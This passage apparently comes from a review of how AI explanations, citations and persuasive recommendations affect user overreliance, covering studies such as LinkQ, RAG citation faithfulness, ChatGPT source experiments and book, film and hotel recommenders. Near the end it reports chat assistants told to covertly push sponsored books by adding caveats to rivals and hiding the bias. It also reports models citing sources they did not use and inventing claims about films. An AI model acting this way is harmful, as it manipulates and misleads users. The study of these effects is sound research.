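The traveller mainly wants to know whether the Corvina is the best of the 212 hotels, which means comparing it with the others. The steps that led to the Corvina may all be accurate, and the traveller can confirm that it costs €140. But the path doesn't show whether the system excluded a better hotel because it was a 16-minute walk away. Showing two or three rejected hotels, with the step at which the system excluded each one, would make the comparison easier.

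In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in a study of people who work with knowledge graphs. They built LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn a question into a database query. One part of the screen draws the query as a path through the graph. Another shows which stage the system has reached, from clarifying the question to summarizing the results. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an explanation by dialogue moves.

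LinkQ answered about 78% of 120 questions correctly in a separate test. For the user study, the researchers deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong. All 14 participants had experience with knowledge graphs and language models. Before they started, the researchers warned them that LinkQ made mistakes and showed them a question that gave unexpected results.

Many participants still believed wrong answers. Experts studied the diagram of the query and generally took the answer to be correct if the query matched how they would have searched. One was certain of the answer before running the query. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for best picture in 2023, a participant wondered if the old film's recent sequel might explain it. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security flaws for Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably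 had none.

A diagram of the query could accurately show how the system searched and still mislead users. For example, a query about the cast of *Poseidon* may have the right structure but start from the wrong entry with that name. One participant asked to see the other entries the model could have chosen.

Participants liked the diagram of stages best, and Li and colleagues suspect that it contributed most to overtrust. It showed that the system was following a sensible procedure, which is little evidence that a particular answer is right. But the study had no group without the diagrams, so it can't show that they made people more trusting. It also found that seven of the 14 participants opened the linked entries to confirm answers and five cross-checked related facts, while four accepted answers without trying to verify them.

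*VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking a language model's answers about food science, cites this study as a reason to help users trace discrepancies between an answer and its evidence. Users can start checking at a mismatch if the display points to one, whereas a display of a successful search mostly gives them reasons to agree with the answer.

### User studies of graph explanations in recommenders

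Studies of recommenders have mostly tested whether people like and understand graph explanations. Purificato and colleagues asked 23 researchers at an institute for textbook research to rate two versions of their paper recommender. One gave a one-sentence reason and showed a path through the graph on request, and the other gave a percentage score and a bar chart. Participants rated the sentence and path as more helpful, and reported more trust and confidence with them. The sentence and path were tested together, so their effects can't be separated. The path was found after the recommendation had been made, whereas the bar chart showed the scores behind the ranking.

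In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) found that people's preferences among explanations didn't match how well they understood them. The researchers first interviewed 12 people about a graph that linked readers to books. The participants mainly judged a recommendation by what they already knew about the book or its author. One called a recommendation relevant because of a favourite author, without seeing how the graph supported it.

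The researchers then redesigned the graph and tested it with 66 people. In the new graph, each dot was a book, and a line joined two books if the same person had read both, so it showed a network of related books rather than a single path to the recommendation. Participants also saw a SHAP chart and a short written explanation, which the researchers call "dialogic" although participants could not reply to it. The graph was the most popular design, and 29 of the 66 participants ranked it first. But the written explanation scored higher on what the study calls objective understanding (p = .046). Usability did not differ significantly between the text and the graph overall, although participants with the most AI expertise found the text more usable.

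The written explanation may have raised understanding scores by giving participants the answer. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about why the system had chosen the book, such as its similarity to books they had picked, and the explanation had just given them that reason. In any case, knowing that a system looks for similar books doesn't help much in judging whether a recommended book is worth reading.

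*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) reports an experiment that measured the quality of people's choices. In it, 30 job candidates, recruiters and company representatives read a CV or a job advertisement and chose the best match from a recommended list. Each person did this once with real explanations and once with random ones, shown as text, a bar chart and a graph. Trust and other ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher with real explanations. Participants chose correctly less often with real explanations, though with so few people this may be chance.

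Schellingerhout concludes that participants mostly used their own reasoning and didn't engage with the explanations. The experiment didn't isolate the graph's effect, since participants could see all three formats. Schellingerhout also didn't report how often participants accepted bad recommendations. The "correct" matches were uncertain too, because they depended on human judgement.

The studies therefore provide very different evidence about overreliance:

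| Study | AI system | How often it was wrong | Comparison | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Simulated maze solver | 20%, or about 25% in experiment 4 | AI's answer alone, other kinds of path | Share of wrong answers accepted |
| Li and colleagues | Language model that queries a knowledge graph | About 22% in a separate test | None | Acceptance of wrong answers, described but not counted |
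| Schellingerhout | Job recommender based on a neural network | No figure given | Random explanations | Correct choices, trust, usefulness |
| Delarue and colleagues | Book recommender | No figure given | Graph, text and SHAP chart | Preference, understanding, usability, curiosity |
| Purificato and colleagues | Research paper recommender | No figure given | Sentence and path, score and bar chart | Perceived understanding, confidence, trust |

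Limited evidence from two studies suggests that graphs can make people more critical. In interviews for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), job candidates needed help to read the graph. Once they understood it, it gave them a better idea of the system's reasoning and made them question whether the recommendation was adequate. One of the researchers who tried the paper recommender found it "unexpectedly personal" and became more critical of its quality. Neither study checked whether the recommendations people doubted were the bad ones.

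## Attribution-based explanations: pointing to the input and to sources

A user who doubts a recommendation needs something to check it against. Attribution-based explanations can supply this, because they tie the output to text that the user can read. They take three main forms:

- **Highlighted passages:** The interface marks the words in a question, document or search result that support the answer.
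- **Something the user said:** The assistant points to the message or remembered fact that prompted a suggestion, for example "You told me in March that you sleep badly near traffic." The user can correct this if it's out of date.
- **Citations:** A number or link after a statement leads to a web page or other document.

Highlights save time, but they can also make an answer more convincing. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), people had up to two minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was right. Those who saw the supporting facts highlighted took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 seconds for those who saw step-by-step answers without highlights. The group with highlights also recognized more of the right answers. But the highlights tended to make people believe an answer was right, which could lead them to accept wrong ones.

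### Where citations come from

Many assistants that search the web use a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The system searches for documents relevant to the user's question.
2. It adds passages from these documents to the text that the language model receives.
3. The model writes an answer based on this text and inserts citations as it goes.

Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built one that sent each finished ChatGPT answer to Google as a search query and cited the top results. Both methods can produce the same numbered citations after a sentence, so users can't tell which one a system uses.

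An assistant may cite a source it didn't use to produce its answer, even when it retrieves documents first. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model may already have learned an answer in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Users may still assume that the assistant got its information from the source it cites, as did a participant quoted in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025).

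The list of citations may also be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a study by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages an assistant seems to have visited from the pages it cited. It warns against treating citations as a full record of what the system retrieved.

Correctness matters more than faithfulness for catching mistakes, because users can check a source even if the assistant found it only after writing the answer. A source the assistant used can be a poor check. If the assistant took a false price from an outdated page, that page will confirm it. Searching for sources that support a finished answer has a similar weakness, because a search for a false claim may find pages that repeat it. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know why the assistant chose something.

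### Missing, irrelevant and misread sources

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 responses to medical questions from AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. About 9% gave users no sources to check, and these tended to be responses to longer questions. The rest cited 8.5 sources on average, more than most people would read.

A source about a different subject may be easy to spot, but it's harder to notice that a page on the right subject doesn't contain the claim.

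A misread source is even harder to detect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet meme claiming that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. The original text said that this might be true of badly placed windmills, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. An assistant that made the same mistake could cite a real and relevant page for a false statement, and the user would have to read the passage closely to notice.

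Even people who read the evidence can misjudge the answer. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) analysed the mistakes people made with an older question-answering system that gave passages as explanations. In 60% to 65% of these mistakes, the answer and the passage sounded plausible but didn't address the question. In another 30% to 35%, the passage misled people because it shared words with the question. One passage contained the right number of baseball teams, 15, but many people settled on a nearby phrase about 30 teams.

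### A fake-news assistant and the claim about overtrust

Deng and colleagues' claim that explanations can reduce overtrust is based on a 2020 study by Mohseni and colleagues, who built an assistant to predict whether news stories were true or fake. It combined four models, all of them now old, and was right about 74% of the time in tests. For the experiment, the researchers arranged the stories, half of which were fake, so that one wrong prediction followed every three right ones. This made the assistant 75% accurate for every participant.

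The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them equally among five groups. After removing people who rushed or barely used the interface, they had data from 201. Participants worked through a queue of headlines with related articles until they had shared 12 stories they thought were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it.

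One group had no AI. The other four could click to see the AI's prediction and confidence score, and three of them could also see explanations. One of these three got coloured keywords, another got charts and key sentences for the articles and their sources, and the third got all of these.

The group with all the explanations did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the prediction and confidence score. In the group with all the explanations, 75.1% of the stories that people shared were true, compared with 68.4% in the group without AI, a borderline result (p = .050).

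Participants estimated the AI's accuracy, which was the study's measure of trust, and the researchers calculated how often they agreed with it:

| | Estimated accuracy (actual accuracy 75%) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 53.1% | About 70% |
| Keywords | 45.6% | 51% |
| Articles and sources | 58.7% | About 70% |
| All explanations | 50.4% | About 70% |

People who saw keywords agreed with the AI significantly less than people in every other group. They also estimated its accuracy to be significantly lower than people who saw articles and sources did (p = .024), but not significantly lower than people who saw no explanation did.

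Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the keywords helped people avoid overtrust by revealing a weak method. Participants' descriptions of how the AI worked give this some support, since 63.5% of those in the keyword group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation. People have reason to be wary of a program that classifies news by its vocabulary, since it may do worse on stories written in a different style.

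But the average participant had no overtrust to reduce, because every group underestimated the AI, and the keyword group underestimated it most. The same AI produced all the predictions, and people who saw articles and sources rated it highest. If the AI's method made it less trustworthy, showing articles and sources did not reveal the problem.

The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers didn't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so the figures don't give an overreliance rate. They also counted agreement only when the participant had opened the prediction, so some of the fall in agreement may reflect people who stopped opening predictions. If people in the keyword group opened every prediction, they disagreed with 49 out of 100 when only about 25 were wrong, so they must have rejected many right ones.

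The study therefore shows that an explanation can make people trust an AI less, but not that explanations prevent overtrust. Testing that would require an AI that people overrate to begin with.

### Sources and written explanations tested separately

Kim and colleagues studied chat assistants, which usually give a written explanation along with an answer. In June 2024, they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, wrong in 13 and missing in one. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 69%.

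They then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19.

Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In one, ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake. Contradictions also made people suspicious, as when ChatGPT told one person that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice.

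The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions using responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong on half of them. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. Each response came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and added them to the finished responses. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

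| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Compared with the answer alone, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right (by 11 points) or wrong (by almost 5). Adding sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers, or overreliance, by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = .002).

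Assistants that search the web often provide both an explanation and sources. With both, participants accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, barely less than the 78.2% they accepted with neither. The explanation seems to have cancelled most of the protection that the sources gave.

All these overreliance rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some participants would have answered wrongly even without the AI.

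The assistant was also much less accurate than current ones, which affects the choice between designs. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, their decisions would be right 74% of the time with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. People catch the most mistakes with sources alone, but they also reject more right answers, so their decisions would be less accurate overall.

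Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so participants may have rejected more of these answers because the three questions were easier. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers.

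Participants opened a source in about 26% of the cases where they had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. They accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time when they had no links, 76% when they had links but didn't open them, and 63% when they opened a source, even though the source was good. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

### Evidence in the same window

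Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model that was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict and certainty score, and could open two passages of evidence without leaving the page. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- **Verdict explanation:** a text explaining how the evidence supported the verdict.
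- **Uncertainty explanation:** a text that pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence to account for the certainty score.
- **No explanation:** a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the score.

For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked whether the claim was true, but people focused on the evidence and ignored the AI. So the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim.

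| | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the predictions could easily be due to chance (p = .164). The uncertainty explanations, which the researchers had expected to reduce overreliance, had no clear effect, and some participants found them confusing. People who saw either type of written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, but this didn't measurably increase their overreliance.

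Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people notice when an explanation was misleading. Some participants described comparing the explanation with the evidence. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. Overreliance was about half as common as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but participants here could also choose to do more research. They could choose this when they were merely unsure, and they did so for about 27% of the correct predictions too.

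The researchers left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants wanted the names, and some looked for other clues to credibility. Several found passages with statistics more credible, which is a weak test because false claims can contain statistics too.

The correlation between trust and following the AI in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from this experiment. It was positive across all participants, but Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups, from −.17 to −.35. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the AI, so these figures are very hard to reconcile, and one set may contain an error.

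### How often people open citations

Almost two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both passages for every claim. People open sources far less often in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

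The study counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and it can't show that the overviews caused people to click less. Many searches don't need checking, but a 1% click rate is low even if only one search in ten needs it.

People expect to click more often than this. In a survey reported by Press Gazette, 34% of people said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview, and 26% of ChatGPT users said the same about its responses. These are shares of people rather than visits, so they can't be compared directly with the browsing data.

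People read few of the sources an AI assistant cites, even when they need sources for their work. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, citing at least four sources, with the help of an assistant based on Perplexity's Sonar Pro model. The assistant gave each person about 26 citations, but people opened sources to read only one to five times on average, depending on how the interface displayed them. They more often hovered over a citation to see a preview.

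### Whether unread citations raise trust

In Ding and colleagues' March 2024 experiment, 303 people asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. People hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Most of the added trust therefore came from citations that people hadn't inspected.

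Some participants saw random citations from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues say that even these raised trust, but their figures are less clear. In their statistical model, a citation added 0.39 points to trust, but if it was random, 0.27 was subtracted from that, leaving a gain of only 0.13 that may be due to chance.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust. They showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on topics such as inflation and vaccines. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. References raised trust compared with the same kind of answer without them, and the increase was no smaller when the references were invented or the links were broken. This is overtrust, because an invented reference gives no reason to believe an answer.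 The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

Most chatbot users interviewed in the US and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* also treated visible sources as proof of accuracy, but few checked them every time.

Citations can raise users' confidence even while they reduce overreliance. When Kim and colleagues added sources to wrong answers that had no explanation, participants accepted fewer of those answers, but their average confidence in their final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The sources in that study were good, and participants opened them about a quarter of the time. If users open 1% of sources, and some of those are irrelevant or misread, citations will probably still raise trust but reduce overreliance much less.

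Putting sources closer to the text may help people use them, but perhaps not always. He and Liu compared four designs: an expandable list, a preview on hover, a list below each answer, and a sidebar that kept each source level with the statement it supported. The design had no significant effect on trust. As the number of citations grew, a language model gave the sidebar group's essays higher scores for combining sources. With few citations, the sidebar group did worse than people with the expandable list. Every group had sources and the researchers didn't track wrong answers, so it's unknown whether any design reduced overreliance.

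## Explanations in recommenders: persuading users or helping them choose

A source can confirm that the Hotel Corvina costs €140, but not that the traveller will enjoy staying there. Two guests can disagree about the same hotel without either being wrong. Researchers therefore can't calculate an overreliance rate until they decide what counts as a wrong recommendation.

Many studies judge an explanation against the person's own later opinion. Someone rates how much they expect to like an item, tries it and rates it again. Overtrust here means liking the item less than the explanation led them to expect. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because it concerns expectations of one item rather than confidence in the whole system. The measure is also imperfect, since a glowing explanation might influence the second rating as well as the first.

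### Rating a book twice

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) used this method to compare three styles of explanation in LIBRA, a book recommender:

- **Keyword style** lists words from the book's description that match the reader's tastes. It is roughly a feature-based explanation.
- **Neighbour style** shows a bar chart of how readers with similar tastes rated the book. It is closest to an example-based explanation, although the examples are other people's opinions and not the AI's past decisions.
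- **Influence style** lists the books the reader had rated earlier that did most to produce the recommendation. It is roughly attribution-based, because it points to parts of the reader's own input.

People rated each book from the explanation, learned more about it from online reviews, and rated it again. The reviews stood in for reading the book. The measure is

> gap = rating from the explanation − rating after learning more

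A positive gap means that the person overestimated the book, and a gap of zero is ideal. The comparison was between the three styles.

Bilgic and Mooney found that the neighbour style led people to overestimate books, while the keyword and influence styles helped them predict their later opinions more accurately. This is probably because a chart of similar readers' ratings doesn't describe the book itself. A system that recommends what similar readers liked will also nearly always have good ratings to show, so the chart can't help users tell good suggestions from bad ones.

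An average gap of zero doesn't prove that an explanation works, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If someone expects to rate two books 5 and 3 but later rates them 3 and 5, the average gap is zero although both guesses were off by two points. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the two sets of ratings were correlated. In a later study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff also measured the average size of the gap, regardless of its direction.

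Herlocker and colleagues (2000) had earlier judged explanations by how much they persuaded people. Using MovieLens, a film recommender, they found that mentioning a favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, though much more so for some people than for others. By this standard, a flattering chart succeeds if it makes someone want to see the film, even if they end up disliking it.

### Seven aims that can conflict

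Tintarev and Masthoff list seven things that an explanation in a recommender might be for:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Give users more confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to accept the recommended item |
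| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

An explanation can achieve one aim and fail at another. "It's a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film, but it isn't transparent if the system picked the film because similar viewers liked it. Transparency can lower trust. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with 341 users of a fitness recommender, people trusted recommendations less when the explanations revealed that the system had used their friends' activities.

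Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict when an item is worse than it sounds. Suppose the traveller would rate the Corvina 4 out of 7 after a stay, and books only hotels they expect to rate at least 5 (the figures are invented):

| Explanation | Expected rating | Rating after the stay | Gap | Books the hotel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guests like you loved it." | 6 | 4 | +2 | Yes |
| "It's quiet and close to the conference, but the rooms are small." | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |

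The flattering explanation is better by Herlocker and colleagues' standard, but the one that mentions the small rooms is better by Bilgic and Mooney's. If the traveller would have rated the hotel 6, the flattering explanation would have been both persuasive and accurate. Researchers who only count bookings can't tell whether a persuasive explanation was also accurate.

### People preferred explanations that helped them less

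Tintarev and Masthoff tested whether tailoring an explanation to someone's interests makes it more effective. They ran four experiments, each with 33 to 48 university staff and students. Three were on films and one was on digital cameras. The items were chosen at random, not by a real recommender, so there was no error rate. This let them study explanations of items people might dislike as well as ones they might enjoy.

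One group saw a basic explanation, such as whether a film was among the top 100 in an online database. A second group saw an untailored explanation, which gave a few properties of the item, and a third saw a tailored one, which gave properties chosen to match their stated interests. For cameras, the basic explanation was a bar chart of customer ratings. The untailored one always gave the price, brand and type, and the tailored one gave the three properties that mattered most to that person.

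The table shows the average size of the gap on a seven-point scale, so lower is better:

| | Films 1 | Films 2 | Cameras | Short films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 1.38 | Not analysed | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Properties, not tailored | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Properties, tailored | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 1.69 |

Tailoring the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any experiment, and for cameras it made accuracy significantly worse. But people rated the tailored camera explanations 3.27 out of 7, compared with 2.38 for the untailored ones. They also answered "no opinion" less often, in 1.6% of first ratings with tailored explanations compared with 16.7% with untailored ones. Hearing about the features they cared about seems to have made people feel more able to judge a camera, but didn't make them better at judging one.

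In the first three experiments, people read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item. Reviews tend to be favourable (the 22 cameras had 326 good ratings and 25 bad ones), so the second rating may have been too high. In the fourth experiment, people watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes. The basic explanation then had the smallest gap, but probably not because it was informative. People declined to give an opinion 28.9% of the time, and those who gave one stayed close to the middle of the scale, where a guess can't be off by more than three points.

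The average gap can be misleading because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. For the short films with untailored properties, it was only −0.08, even though people's guesses were off by 1.78 points on average.

On average, people underestimated the items in every condition of all four experiments. The camera bar charts didn't inflate expectations, although Tintarev and Masthoff had predicted they would, based on Bilgic and Mooney's result. Some participants distrusted charts with few ratings or no negative ones, and one said there had to be some opposers. The charts also covered all customers, not just those with similar tastes, which may have made them less persuasive. A flattering chart can cause overtrust, but some people discount it.

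### Better explanations and more trust in the adviser

The explanations in these experiments were short and formulaic. In *Let Me Explain*, Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2019) compared film recommendations from people with those from an automated system. The human advisers wrote short texts about the films they recommended, while the system based its explanations on similarities between films. Over two rounds, participants rated the human explanations as better. When they thought an explanation was good, they also tended to rate the recommendation more highly and trust its source more.

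Kunkel and colleagues conclude that recommenders should give richer explanations to seem more trustworthy. That is good advice for a system whose recommendations are better than people think. For a poor recommender, richer explanations could produce overtrust, since people may trust it because it writes well. The human advisers both chose and explained the films, so better explanations could have accompanied better choices. But a language model can write an equally warm and detailed explanation for a film that someone else, such as an advertiser, has chosen.

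### Reasons written by language models

Language models have made tailored explanations easy to produce. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) tested these explanations with 759 people in the US. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, recommended films to each person based on popular films they had seen. One group got no explanation, another got a general description of the film's appeal, and a third got an explanation that linked the film to their viewing history. The study didn't measure how often the recommendations were bad.

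| | Willing to watch the film (1–7) | Understanding and trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.61 | 4.94 |
| General explanation | 4.36 | 4.97 |
| Linked to viewing history | 4.85 | 5.38 |

People were less willing to watch a film with the general explanations than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant after controlling for their characteristics. The linked explanations made them more willing. Nobody watched the films during the study, so it can't show whether this greater willingness led to good choices or disappointment.

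Users might be disappointed, because the researchers had recorded which films people had seen but not whether they liked them, and had told the model to highlight how the new film appealed to that history. Someone who had hated a film could therefore read that the new one was perfect for them because it was similar. Feng and colleagues observed that the model tended to assume people liked the films they had watched, and they warn that this could eventually erode trust. Still, the explanations helped some people decide against recommended films. One man said he had understood that the films weren't for him.

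Feng and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Silva and colleagues, in which 94 people rated ChatGPT's explanations of film recommendations. Personalized explanations were more persuasive than generic ones when confidence in the recommendation was low. If this holds more widely, personalizing an explanation increases its persuasiveness most when users have the most reason to be careful.

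### When the explanation is untrue

A conversational recommender asks about the user's tastes, makes suggestions and defends them over several turns. *Beyond Persuasion* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Deng, who proposed the four types of explanation, examines how such systems come to produce false claims about films. In its example, a user wants a comedy and the system presents *Mission: Impossible* as one. A user who doesn't know the film may accept the recommendation and discover only while watching that it isn't a comedy.

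The researchers found that explanations containing false claims had more in common with what the user had said, and less with the facts about the film, than accurate explanations from the same recommender. The model seems to have repeated the user's wishes as if they described the film. This is a particular problem for attribution-based explanations that quote the user. "You said you wanted something funny" may be an accurate quotation, but it isn't evidence that the film is funny.

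Qin and colleagues tried to fix the problem in two steps:

1. The system looks up facts about the film and chooses one of six persuasive strategies, such as citing awards, describing the plot or mentioning other viewers' ratings. It then writes an explanation.
2. A language model compares each claim with the facts, without seeing the conversation. If it finds a mistake, the system rewrites the explanation, up to two times.

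This raised the average factual accuracy score to 4.15 and 4.20 out of 5 on two standard sets of film conversations, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best of the other systems. The explanations also scored higher for persuasiveness overall. But when the researchers repeatedly corrected explanations of middling accuracy, persuasiveness sometimes fell, because the system often just deleted the false claims, some of which had evidently made the explanations more persuasive.

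GPT-3.5 simulated all the users in these conversations, and GPT-4o did the scoring. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 for the intention to watch and 0.62 for accuracy, so they are only a moderately good substitute for people's judgements.

The measure of persuasiveness has its own problem. GPT-4o rated its intention to watch a film from the title alone (*pre*), after the explanation (*post*), and after seeing full information (*true*). The score was

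> persuasiveness = 1 − (true − post) / (true − pre)

Suppose the intention is 2 based on the title and 4 with full information. An explanation that raises it to 4 scores 1, which should be ideal, but one that oversells the film, raising it to 5, scores 1.5. The formula gives exaggeration a higher score than accuracy whenever a film is better than its title suggests, although it does penalize overselling when the film is worse.

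Asking a language model to be more persuasive can also change the wording of its explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports on a model that was asked to explain its predictions at different levels of persuasiveness. The most extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Accuracy checks would catch some of this, but an explanation can manipulate people without saying anything false.

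### A shopping assistant with something to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a recommender has a hidden reason for its choices. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles in January and February 2026. They used either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

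The researchers randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, usually without telling participants. This meant sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. Detection in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

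| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting by itself made little difference, since people chose sponsored books about as often with the assistant that gave neutral descriptions as with the search page. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the assistant was told to persuade them. The results were similar for all five models.

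The warning and labels gave the real reason the assistant favoured certain books, as the missing row for the hotel's commission would have done in a feature-based explanation. Yet the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments. A label shows which book is promoted, but not that the assistant is talking down the others.

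The assistants added caveats and warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics had the strongest links to people choosing a sponsored book, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the person. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. The assistants rarely made things up, but did so about 3 points more often for sponsored books.

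This experiment comes closer than the fake-news study to testing overtrust as Deng and colleagues define it, which is going along with disrespectful behaviour. Covertly steering someone towards a sponsor's product is plausibly disrespectful. Most people who used the persuasive assistant noticed no bias, and disclosure didn't clearly help them resist. However, the experiment tested sales pitches and a disclosure label rather than any of the four types of explanation designed to inform users.

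### Can persuasion serve the user?

A persuasive explanation can help the person it persuades. Tintarev and Masthoff's participants usually underestimated how much they would like things, so a little encouragement might have made their expectations more accurate. Someone who never picks black-and-white films needs a good reason to try one, even if they would love it. If the film suits them, both the viewer and the streaming service benefit.

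Salvi and colleagues have some evidence that the persuaded readers valued their books. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive assistant. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still kept it, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction.

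But people made both choices before reading the book. A pitch that raised their expectations too high would also make them want to keep it, just as the flattering explanation led the traveller to book the Corvina. The study measured how strongly people were persuaded, not whether they were right to be. A book is also a cheap, low-risk product, and a bad choice of hotel or insurance policy would cost more.

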